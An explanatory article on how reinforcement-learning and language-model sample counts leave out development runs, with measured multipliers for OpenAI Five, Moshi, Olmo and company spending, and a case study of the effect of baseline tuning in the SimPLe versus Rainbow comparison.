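# Measuring the full cost of sample efficiency: samples in the final training run and samples used in research and development

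## What sample efficiency counts and what it leaves out

Sample efficiency measures how little data a machine-learning algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance. It matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and has to gather its own data. Published figures nearly always count only the data from the training run that produced the result. Researchers have usually done many earlier runs to choose settings or test ideas they later dropped, and some of those runs failed because of bugs. The figures exclude the data from these earlier runs, and readers can't tell from them how many there were.

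### Learning by interaction

The agent is the program that learns. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game, or a robot arm and the table in front of it. At every step, the agent observes the environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Each step is one sample. For language models, the comparable unit is a training example or a token, which is a word or a piece of one. An episode is a series of steps with a natural beginning and end, such as one game from the first life to the last.

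An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a mapping from states of the environment to probability distributions over actions. Training searches for a policy with a high expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

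Experience should be counted in steps rather than episodes because episodes can differ greatly in length. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two agents in a maze. In the first episode, one agent explores for 9,999 steps, while the other finds the goal in 100. In the second episode, the agent that explored longer appears to be a much faster learner, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

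Most of this research uses simulators, programs that stand in for a real environment. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator by the absence of real consequences. The software records what an action would have led to, but nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt. Samples from a simulator are therefore easy to collect, which is probably a large part of why researchers seldom count the ones they throw away.

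An algorithm also has hyperparameters, which are settings that someone fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights). A configuration is one complete choice of these values. Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm with its configuration filled in a "fully-specified algorithm". A sample count holds only for the configuration that someone chose, which is easy to forget because a name such as DQN (the algorithm that made deep reinforcement learning famous on Atari games) refers to the method in general.

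Results differ from run to run even when every setting is the same, because the network usually starts from random weights and the agent's experience depends partly on chance. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run. Papers also compare a new method with an existing one, called the baseline, because a score means little on its own.

### Frames and interactions

Sample counts for Atari games are given in either frames or interactions. Most Atari agents choose an action on every fourth frame, and the action is repeated on the frames in between. A budget of 100,000 interactions therefore covers 400,000 frames, which Kaiser and colleagues equate to about two hours of play. This budget is known as Atari 100k, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses it with the same conversion. The older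 standard budget of 200 million is counted in frames. It equals 50 million interactions, so it is 500 times the Atari 100k budget, not 2,000 times, which is the result of dividing 200 million by 100,000 without converting units.

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo et al., 2024) calls the naming "frustratingly confusing", and its own footnote converts 200 million frames into 500,000 actions, when the correct figure at four frames per action is 50 million. *Go-Explore* (2019) avoids the confusion by using "game frames" for what the emulator produces and "training frames" for what the agent sees and acts on. Four frames per action is only a convention. The Atari experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) use an effective skip of 16, so 100,000 decisions would span 1.6 million frames.

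### The definition, and why it fixes the score

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, gives the definition that suits comparisons over time:

sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task)

Dorner prefers to fix the score and compare the number of samples, rather than fix the number of samples and compare scores, because the result is easier to interpret. If one algorithm needs twice as many samples as another to reach the same score, it is half as efficient, whatever the game. Twice the score is harder to interpret because the next hundred points may be trivial in one game and very hard in another. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, also fix performance when they measure computation. They give an example from image recognition,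 where raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both gains are five points. The first gain removes all but one in 500 of the remaining errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

The drawback of this choice is that efficiency is specific to a particular score. Dorner's data include an Atari agent called LASER that did very well after 200 million frames but improved almost linearly throughout training. It reached the lower scores used as targets no faster than its rivals, so it was not an advance by this measure.

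Dorner estimated that sample efficiency on Atari had doubled every 10 to 18 months, using sample counts read off the training curves in published papers. Each curve starts at zero when the final run starts, so these counts leave out any samples the researchers used earlier.

Dorner lists as a limitation that the number of samples used to train the final agent understates the number used in research and development, often greatly. Dorner's example is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. Its engineers kept changing the network during the original training, and a rerun with the finished design took less than a third as long. Hyperparameter tuning also uses samples, which papers often leave out. Hernandez and Brown had earlier described the same gap for computation and noted that it can distort a trend in either direction. Some inventions make training work across a wider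 range of settings, so total computation falls by more than the final run shows. With automated searches for network designs, the final run overstates the reduction.

Dorner adds that the omission may matter less for real applications if good hyperparameters carry over from one task to another, because engineers could then tune them in simulation and save the expensive real samples for the final run.

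In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that one or two hyperparameters dominated in each environment, but which ones varied between environments. For the widely used algorithm PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, while the clip range, which limits how far one update can change the policy, mattered most on the simpler Pendulum task. They also observe that the settings recommended by software libraries typically transfer badly to other environments or algorithms. Dorner, discussing whether the trends will last, concedes that hyperparameters often fail to transfer to new settings.

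This evidence is about moving to a different task, though. The qualification may well hold for an engineer who has a faithful simulator of the exact machine in question, but it helps little without one. Patterson and colleagues give the example of cooling a data centre, where trying even a handful of configurations on the live system can be unrealistic.

### Five layers of cost

The samples behind a published result form five layers, and the innermost is the final run.

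The next category is repeats of that run with other seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows why they are necessary. It reports ten training runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, that differed only in the seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from two different methods. Yet *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) cites a review in which every deep reinforcement learning paper used five seeds or fewer. In one sense, repeats don't add to the samples a method needs, because they measure the result and don't produce it. But when researchers run several seeds and publish only the best, a practice that both papers describe, the rejected runs count as part of the search.

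Tuning on the task can also require samples. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) treats the computation behind a machine-learning result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of examples, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Counting samples instead of computation leaves D × H. In ordinary supervised learning, D × H overstates the data used, because all H experiments can train on the same D examples, so tuning takes more computation but no new data. A reinforcement learning agent normally collects D new samples in each of the H runs, so its total is D × H.

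H grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. With three values per hyperparameter, a full grid has 9 configurations for two hyperparameters and 81 for four. For seven, Eimer and colleagues calculate 2,187. Testing each configuration on several seeds multiplies the number of runs. One method that Eimer and colleagues used as a baseline had gone through 810 tuning runs. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trend for leading algorithms to have more hyperparameters than the ones they replace.

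The fourth layer consists of discarded variants and bugs. Patterson and colleagues point out that designers spend months trying versions of an algorithm, tuning them and searching for environments where it performs well. This work can be measured if the training logs survive. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, to separate debugging, failed runs, design and tuning (including abandoned directions), final training, and later experiments that check which design choices mattered.

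The outermost layer is knowledge from earlier projects. The 2026 Atari paper on deep Q-learning follows a standard software package in shrinking each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels, stacking four frames into one observation and beginning each game with up to 30 idle moves. Obando-Ceron and colleagues write that researchers typically either inherit hyperparameters from previous methods or tune them for the new one. Somebody once used samples to find out that these inherited choices work, and hundreds of later projects rely on that discovery. Counting those samples in full for each project would count them hundreds of times, and dividing them fairly would require knowing how many projects are still to come, so this layer has no definite size for a single method.

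Papers usually report the final run as a learning curve, often with the number of seeds behind it. They report much less about the work that led up to it. Eimer and colleagues found that most papers give only the final hyperparameters or the grid they searched, that many do not explain how they chose their configuration, and that few name the seeds they tuned on. Schwartz and colleagues likewise note that researchers often underreport the number of experiments. Papers hardly ever mention abandoned variants, and they cite the earlier work they build on without counting the samples it used.

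### An invented example

Suppose method A reaches a target score with 100,000 samples, after its developers tried 81 configurations. Method B needs 300,000 samples to reach the same score, after its developers tried 9 configurations. Each configuration was run once, at full length, and the best run counts as the final run.

Counting only the final run, A is three times as sample-efficient as B. But A used 81 × 100,000 = 8.1 million samples in total, while B used 9 × 300,000 = 2.7 million, which makes B three times as efficient overall. If each team trains its winning configuration once more to get a clean final run, the totals rise to 8.2 and 3.0 million, and B still leads by a factor of 2.7.

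Which method uses fewer samples in total depends largely on whether the chosen settings work on other tasks. If they do, the losing trials are needed only once, and they use 8.0 million samples for A's 80 trials and 2.4 million for B's 8. Each agent trained after that uses 100,000 samples with A and 300,000 with B, so the totals are equal at the 28th agent, at 10.8 million each, and A uses fewer from then on. If every task needs its own search of the same size, A always uses more samples than B.

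The total measures how many samples a project used, but readers want to know how many the algorithm needs, which may be fewer. A's inventors tried 81 configurations, but the ninth may already have reached the score in 110,000 samples, and the 72 that followed may have improved the result very little. That is a reason to be careful with the total, but hardly a reason to count only the final run, because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "Hyperparameter tuning is part of the method."

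### Three questions

Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the count is clear. It may be meant to measure the training needed to repeat a published result, to use the method on a new task, or to invent the method. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) reported these separately for their own language-processing model in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Training the model once took one job, tuning it for a new dataset would take an estimated 24, and all the research and development had taken 4,789.

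| Layer | To repeat the result | To use the method on a new task | To invent the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | counts | counts | counts |
| Repeats with other seeds | count, if the aim is to check the result | count, if one needs to know how reliable it is | count |
| Tuning on the task | does not count, if the paper gives the settings | counts, unless old settings carry over | counts |
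| Discarded variants and bugs | do not count | do not count, unless the method has to change | count |
| Knowledge from earlier projects | does not count | does not count | counts in principle, with no agreed share |

A student who wants to reproduce A or B from a complete paper should compare the final runs, where A uses fewer samples. An engineer with a new robot and no simulator of it should compare the totals and choose B, unless there is good reason to think that A's settings will work unchanged. The figures of 8.1 and 2.7 million leave out abandoned variants and bugs, so they don't show how many samples it took to invent either method.

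## How large development costs are where they have been measured

Very few teams have published enough to compare a final run with all the work that led up to it. Most of these teams report computation, either in arithmetic operations or in hours on GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training. For some companies, only spending is known. In each case, the useful number is a multiplier, the project's total divided by the amount the final run used. The multipliers were 81 and 9 for methods A and B in the invented example, and they range from 1.5 to more than 25 for the real projects below.

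### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system that Dorner used as an example, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an unusual project, because most of the development happened inside a single training run. It began in June 2018, and by the championship match it had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second, kept up for a day.)

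The engineers changed the network and the training procedure as they learned what worked, and they added parts of the game they had left out at first, such as more heroes and items. Valve, the game's publisher, also released new versions, and the agent had to play the current one to face professionals. The team moved to version 7.21d only eight days before the match. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken far too long, so the team developed "surgery", a way of editing a trained network to fit a new design without losing its skill.

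The simplest case is adding units to a layer. Suppose one layer turns its input x into y = W₁x + B₁, and the next turns y into z = W₂y + B₂. Extra units make y longer, so W₁, B₁ and W₂ all have to grow. Surgery fills the new entries of W₁ and B₁ with random numbers and the new columns of W₂ with zeros. The next layer then multiplies the new units by zero, so z is unchanged and the agent plays exactly as before. Further training changes the zeros wherever the new units help.

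This didn't work for the largest change, in August 2018, when the team doubled the size of the network's memory layer, increasing the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Because that layer feeds its output back into itself, random weights of ordinary size would have disturbed the old units, and zeros would have left the new units permanently identical to each other. The team used random weights just small enough not to reduce the agent's measured skill. For some changes to the game, they gradually raised the share of training games with the new feature from 0 to 100%. If skill dropped, they went back and raised the share more slowly.

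They performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, not counting many that failed. Then they trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code on the final version of the game. This took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days. Dividing 770 by 150 gives a multiplier of 5.1, or between 4.6 and 5.7 given the error ranges. If Rerun counts as the project's final run, the total should also include its computation, which raises the multiplier to 6.1.

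Rerun also ended up much stronger than the final OpenAI Five, winning over 98% of games against it, and was still improving when the team stopped it. Dorner's definition requires comparing runs at the same score. To match OpenAI Five's final score, Rerun would have needed less than 150, so the multiplier would be higher.

Berner and colleagues report that the edited network, OpenAI Five, levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was trained afresh, but they don't isolate the cause. Any of several differences may have held OpenAI Five back. Rerun had the full-sized network from the start, never had to learn an outdated version of the game, and followed a simplified hyperparameter schedule. The team ran many hyperparameter experiments on OpenAI Five in the middle of training and reversed some of them. OpenAI Five also carried obsolete inputs, fixed at constant values, because surgery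 could add parts to a network much more easily than remove them.

OpenAI could not have saved four-fifths of the computation by starting with Rerun, because Rerun's code and settings came out of the first run, as Berner and colleagues point out. It is harder to say how much of the extra computation went into finding a good method. Some of it was needed because the game changed during the first run, which would not happen to a team with a fixed task. Berner and colleagues say that if the final environment had been available from the start, there would have been no reason to train on an earlier one.

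The omissions have the opposite effect. The figure of 770 covers only the computation for updating the network, which was about 30% of the running cost. Most of the other 70% went on playing the games and choosing the agent's moves, but Rerun's figure leaves out the same things, so the ratio may not change much. Also missing are side experiments, false starts and any training from before the last restart, and Berner and colleagues advise taking the figure for OpenAI Five with "a large grain of salt". The side experiments were probably small next to the main run, at least later on. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that by the time of a tournament the previous August, the vast majority of the project's computation was going into that one model.

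The published settings also allow a rough count in samples, which is rare. The agent acts on every fourth frame of a 30-frame-per-second game, or 7.5 times per second of play. OpenAI put OpenAI Five's total experience at about 45,000 years of play, which works out at 10.7 trillion steps. Rerun went through about 56,000 versions of its network, with 32 updates per version and 983,040 steps per update, for a total of 1.8 trillion steps, nearly all of them used only once. OpenAI Five therefore used about 6 times as many steps as Rerun, slightly above the ratio of 5.1 for computation. The difference is plausible, since OpenAI Five had the small network for roughly the first 40% of its versions, when each step took less computation.

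### Moshi

OpenAI Five had one long run and one clean repeat. For the speech model Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues had logs of 3,534 separate runs and overall figures for the language model it was built on. The project took nine months and used 372 GPU-years of compute. Training the released versions took less than 4% of that compute, so the multiplier from final training to the whole project is above 25.

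Design and tuning took 71%, failed runs 10%, and debugging 3.9%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one design choice at a time to see whether it mattered). Most of these came after the final model had been trained, so they didn't help develop it. Without them, the multiplier is still above 22.

López-Rauhut and colleagues also break down the same GPU time by activity within each run, this time leaving out the language model. Periodic tests of the partly trained models took 7.2%, and checks on held-out data took another 2.8%. These percentages overlap with the ones above because a failed run includes its own tests, so adding the two sets together would count some GPU time twice.

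The parts of Moshi differ far more than the average suggests:

| Part of Moshi | Final run as a share of its total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Generator of synthetic speech data, second training stage | 10.6% | 9 |
| Main model, first training stage | 3.9% | 26 |
| Main model, second training stage | 0.9% | 111 |
| Tokenizer, which turns sound into tokens | 0.9% | 111 |

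The language model was a fairly standard design, and its developers could draw on years of published experience. The data generator was a variant of the main model, which the team had already worked out. In both cases, much of the search was done before the count began. A low multiplier can therefore mean either that a method is easy to get working or only that others had already worked out how to do it.

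López-Rauhut and colleagues also give this as one reason for Moshi's unusually low final share. Kyutai was a new laboratory with no earlier projects to draw on, while an established one can reuse work already counted toward a previous model. For comparison, they quote a final share of 31% for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, though that figure covers only work on the cluster that trained the final model.

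Counting runs is a poor substitute for measuring the computation they use. In the logs, 42% of Moshi's runs failed, but most failures were short, and together they used only a tenth of the computation. Just 13% of the runs used 89% of it. Because runs can differ this much, the 4,789 jobs that Strubell and colleagues counted for their own model are hard to compare with any multiplier here.

### What other developers have disclosed

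The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has published the fullest accounts of language model development, covering two generations of models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. Development took 813 runs and 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, so the total was 1.7 times the GPU-hours used in the final runs. For electricity, the multiplier was 1.5, with 459 megawatt-hours used in development and 913 in the final runs.

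*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the next generation, Olmo 3, took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which final runs used 1.49 million. Development made up 82.2% of the total, and the multiplier is 5.6. The final runs produced a whole family of models, in two sizes and with separate versions for following instructions and for extended reasoning. The total excludes 4.9 million hours spent generating synthetic training data on a different type of chip, whose hours aren't comparable.

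The 2026 paper understates the increase in development's share of computation. It gives the earlier share as about 50% of the total, but the 2025 paper reported that development was equal to about 50% of training. As a share of the total, development was a third by electricity, or 41% by GPU-hours.

The 2026 paper attributes the growth to the number of training stages, each with its own settings and data to work out. The breakdown by stage partly supports this:

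| Stage of Olmo 3 | Share spent on development | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Further training on selected data, with tests of data mixtures | 97.5% | 40 |
| Training on example answers | 92.9% | 14 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91.8% | 12 |

The later stages have much higher multipliers because their final runs are short and the team tried many alternatives. But pretraining alone has a multiplier of 3.2, nearly double the figure for the whole previous generation, so the extra stages can't explain all of the increase.

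Most developers disclose much less. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It stated that this covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes how many people nevertheless took the figure for the full cost of the model. DeepSeek did not publish the excluded costs, so no multiplier can be calculated.

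### Company spending

For a few companies, outsiders can use financial information to estimate the ratio of total R&D compute spending to spending on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did this for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, which gives ratios of 10.4, 4.4 and 8.1.

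MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. It came to $141 million and $216 million over the periods used, each a year long. The cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the number of operations needed to train each released model, and converted it into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × utilization) × price per GPU-hour

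Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. The article assumes 15 to 35% for most training. For reinforcement learning, where utilization is lower, it gives 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. It also assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00, and uses 50,000 random combinations of values to test how much the answer varies. Because companies pay for computation some months before a release, the article matches each year's spending with models released over a 12-month period that starts one quarter later.

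The result for MiniMax depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. The final run of one of them, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs in MiniMax's total falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4 to 23.5%, or a multiplier between about 4 and 16. This calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the total, so it understates the share for the other models. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers, so its true share is lower if it also did much research on its own machines.

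The estimate for OpenAI, which covers 2024, is older and less precise. Epoch AI, the research organization that published both analyses, based it on press reports of documents shown to investors that September, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training computation and $1 billion for research computation, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was one of two yearly portions, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. The share spent on final training runs would be 12% if the $1 billion were the whole research cost, and 8% if the cost were spread over three years.

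That assumption matters less than the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days. The low end of every range, including price, gives a cost of $130 million, and the high end gives $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 9.6%. The finding that most of the money went elsewhere is much safer, because even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would have taken under a quarter of the $5 billion.

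Company totals also include basic research, synthetic data and models that were never released. Some of this work will benefit later products, so a multiplier of 10 doesn't mean that any particular OpenAI model cost ten times as much to develop as its final training run.

Final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending because they use the hardware better. Engineers tune them to keep every chip busy, whereas experiments crash, wait for one another or stop for debugging. If final runs take 10% of the money but get twice as many operations out of each dollar as experiments do, they account for 18% of the operations, and the multiplier drops from 10 to 5.5. Denain and Wu make this point, but the 2026 paper by Morrison and colleagues cites it with the direction reversed and wrongly concludes that the gap would be larger in operations than in spending.

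### The multipliers compared

| Project | What was measured | Total ÷ final run | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five and Rerun | Operations for updating the network | 5.1, or 6.1 with Rerun in the total | The game changed; side experiments missing |
| OpenAI Five and Rerun | Steps of play, rough estimate | 6, or 7 with Rerun in the total | Calculated from rounded figures |
| Moshi | GPU time | Above 25 | New laboratory, new kind of model |
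| BLOOM | Computation | 3.2 | Covers part of the project |
| OLMo models up to 13 billion parameters | GPU-hours | 1.7 | 1.5 by electricity |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 5.6 | Synthetic data excluded |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Money | 10.4 | Press reports and projections |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | Money | 8.1 | Only fees to outside providers |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | Money | 4.4 | About 8 without its video models |

Most of these multipliers lie between 3 and 10, but that range can't serve as a standard correction for other projects. The sample is very small and includes only organizations that chose or were required to disclose their figures. All but one of the projects built language or speech models. Within Moshi, the multiplier ranges from 6.5 to more than 100.

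### From computation to samples

Only one row of the table is in samples. The others can stand in for samples to the extent that a sample took the same amount of computation during development as in the final run:

sample multiplier = computation multiplier × (computation per sample in the final run ÷ average computation per sample over the whole project)

For an agent that learns in a simulator, the last factor is close to 1 if the network keeps its size and the algorithm makes the same number of updates per step. OpenAI Five roughly meets these conditions, and its two ratios are close. The factor can be far from 1 when an algorithm reuses its experience. An agent that makes eight updates per step uses much more computation per sample than one that makes a single update. If a team tries both during development, the number of steps can't be worked out from the total computation alone.

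Computation is also not proportional to tokens when experiments use smaller models than the final run. *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, tested design choices for its model SmolLM3 on a version with about 1.2 billion parameters, using 45 billion tokens per test. The final model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens. Since computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, each test used 0.4% of the final run's tokens but only 0.16% of its computation. A multiplier based on computation would understate the tokens processed in such tests by a factor of 2.5.

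Different language-model experiments can process the same tokens, however, so a project with a multiplier of 5.6 in GPU-hours may have needed hardly any data beyond what the final run used. A tenth of Moshi's GPU time outside its language model went to evaluation and validation, which involved no training. For pretraining, these multipliers are therefore a reasonable measure of the compute used in development but a poor measure of how much data was needed.

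Reinforcement learning on language models is closer to the game-playing case, because the model has to write new answers for each run. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues count the GPU hours used to generate answers separately from those used to update the model. Generating answers took 909,581 GPU hours over the whole project and 79,537 in the final runs, a multiplier of 11.4. These hours are a fair proxy for the number of tokens generated, as long as the mix of model sizes and answer lengths was similar throughout. If the team ran more of its experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the larger one, which would have saved compute, each hour of development produced more tokens than an hour of the final runs, and the multiplier in samples was higher than 11.4.

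## How unequal tuning can create an apparent gain: the Atari 100k case

Ignoring development work can also distort a comparison between two methods. If researchers choose a new method's settings under the test conditions but take the baseline's settings from elsewhere, part of the difference in scores comes from the settings. The best-documented example is SimPLe, an algorithm that Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019 along with the Atari 100k benchmark.

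### SimPLe and Rainbow

SimPLe learns a model of the game that predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the agent's action. In each round of training, the agent plays 6,400 steps of the real game, SimPLe improves the model with the new data, and the agent practises for at least 800,000 steps inside the model. Prediction errors build up, so each stretch of simulated play lasts only about 50 steps and starts from a position recorded in the real game. By the end, the agent has taken 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones.

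The main baseline was Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN and was the leading algorithm of its type. Its inventors had chosen its settings for the older standard budget of 50 million interactions. Kaiser and colleagues reported that Rainbow needed at least twice as many interactions to reach SimPLe's score on more than half of 26 games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway.

The paper's appendix does list a search over five hyperparameters, meant to tune Rainbow for short runs. But the search used only one game, Pong, and runs of a million interactions, ten times the length of the test. It ended with the values Rainbow already had.

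At least two of those values suit a short run badly. Rainbow began learning only after it had collected 20,000 steps of experience, which is 0.04% of a 50-million-step run but 20% of a 100,000-step run. It then updated its network only every fourth step. The search had included an earlier start and an update on every step, but with the winning settings Rainbow scored 20.6 out of a possible 21 after a million steps of Pong, so faster learning could hardly have raised its final score.

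Kaiser and colleagues tested SimPLe's own variants under much more relevant conditions. They compared eight variants at 100,000 interactions on 36 games, including all 26 in the final comparison. They chose those 26 after seeing results, keeping games where SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play. This rule excludes any game where both agents failed to beat random play, even if a better-tuned Rainbow would have succeeded.

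Rainbow may still have had the larger tuning budget. The listed values make 96 combinations, and running each one five times for a million interactions would take 480 million interactions. The eight SimPLe variants, at five runs per game, used about 147 million. If the team ran the whole grid, Rainbow's problem was being tuned on the wrong task and at the wrong run length.

### Two re-tests

The first response came from van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* Van Hasselt and Hessel had helped to invent Rainbow. The paper pointed out that Rainbow already does something similar to practising in a model by storing and replaying its experience. Replay can't produce new situations, but it reproduces past ones accurately. They therefore expected Rainbow to do at least as well as SimPLe if it could replay its experience more often.

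The second response, *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency* (Kielak, 2020), focused on the number of network updates per interaction. SimPLe's simulated steps all derive from the same 100,000 real ones, so they can't carry more information about the game, but they allow many more updates. Standard Rainbow makes 0.25 updates per interaction. Kielak calculated that SimPLe would make the equivalent of 31.5 if its learner were a DQN, though this is only a rough guide because the learner is actually PPO. Kielak's "overtrained" Rainbow, OTRainbow, makes eight updates per interaction.

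| | Standard Rainbow | Data-efficient Rainbow | OTRainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Updates per step after that | 0.25 | 1 | 8 |
| Updates in a 100,000-step run | 20,000 | 98,400 | 640,000 |
| Recorded steps replayed, at 32 per update | 0.6 million | 3.1 million | 20 million |
| Steps of real reward in each learning target | 3 | 20 | 3 |

Both re-tests also changed other settings. Data-efficient Rainbow has a smaller network and a higher learning rate, while OTRainbow reduces random exploration sooner.

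Van Hasselt and colleagues measured performance by the median human-normalized score over the 26 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Data-efficient Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 interactions and was roughly 25% ahead at 100,000. They report that it won 17 of the 26 games, although their table of scores shows 16.

Those SimPLe scores came from the first version of the paper. Kaiser and colleagues later improved them by training the game model five times as long on the same amount of real data. Compared with the new scores, data-efficient Rainbow scores higher on 13 games and lower on 13, and the later version of the SimPLe paper acknowledges that the two methods perform about equally well.

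Kielak compared OTRainbow with the improved SimPLe and also found 13 wins each. OTRainbow's median score was 20.4%, twice SimPLe's 10.2%, but SimPLe had the higher mean, 37% to 29%. SimPLe did far better in a few games, such as Boxing and Crazy Climber, which raised its mean but not its median. OTRainbow beat the Rainbow baseline from the SimPLe paper on every game. On Freeway, the showcase for SimPLe, OTRainbow scored 25.0, compared with 16.7 for SimPLe and 0.1 for the original baseline.

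The small number of runs is another reason not to conclude that either agent is better. SimPLe and data-efficient Rainbow each had five runs per game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports 100 training runs for each of five Atari 100k agents, including both re-tuned Rainbows, and finds that a reliable median takes roughly 50 to 100 runs. A 25% lead from five runs could therefore easily be luck.

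The difference in computing time is much clearer. OTRainbow finished a run within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks. SimPLe's game model needs about 32 milliseconds to produce a frame on a GPU, while the real Atari emulator needs 0.4 milliseconds. At those speeds, 15.2 million steps take five and a half days in the model and under two hours in the emulator. SimPLe's approach makes sense only where real steps are slow, expensive or dangerous.

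### How much of the gain was tuning

The reported gain over a badly tuned baseline has two parts:

reported gain = (new method − well-tuned baseline) + (well-tuned baseline − original baseline)

The first bracket is the advantage of the new idea, and the second is the effect of tuning the old one. Kielak's results allow a rough calculation, with OTRainbow as the well-tuned baseline and all figures in percentage points of human-normalized score:

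| | By median | By mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain of SimPLe over Rainbow | 7.9 | 26.0 |
| Part due to tuning Rainbow | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| Part left for the new idea | −10.3 | 8.3 |

Tuning accounts for more than the whole gain in median score and about two-thirds of the gain in mean score, where SimPLe keeps a real advantage. Better settings for either algorithm would change these shares. A trend line that used the original comparison without adjusting for tuning would count the entire gain as algorithmic progress.

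Kielak concluded that most of the recent methods had improved results only by making more updates, which is more than the re-tests support. They show that a simpler algorithm can reach about the same level with extra updates, but nobody ran SimPLe without extra updates.

The ablations by van Hasselt and colleagues give better evidence that the number of updates matters. When they went back to one update every four steps and kept the other changes, performance dropped sharply. Using four times as many recorded steps in each update didn't make up for the drop, even though it kept the total amount of replay the same. The length of the learning target mattered less, with no significant difference between 10 and 20 steps.

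Kielak found the same pattern in a second method, Episodic Backward Update, which learns from whole episodes at a time. At 2.5 million interactions, it had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but it won on only 14 against a DQN that updated on every step.

### Computation in place of data

An update on stored experience takes computation but no new samples, so it doesn't raise the usual sample count. An algorithm can therefore look more sample-efficient simply because its designers had it make more updates per sample. For someone training a real robot, the extra updates may be well worth the computation. They make a comparison misleading only when one algorithm gets them and the other doesn't.

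The number of updates per step can only be raised so far, because networks tend to overfit to their earliest experience. Later agents get around this limit by resetting part of the network at regular intervals, which allowed an agent called SR-SPR to make as many as 16 updates per step. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which builds on SR-SPR with a larger network and normally makes eight updates per step. Both agents score higher with more updates per step.

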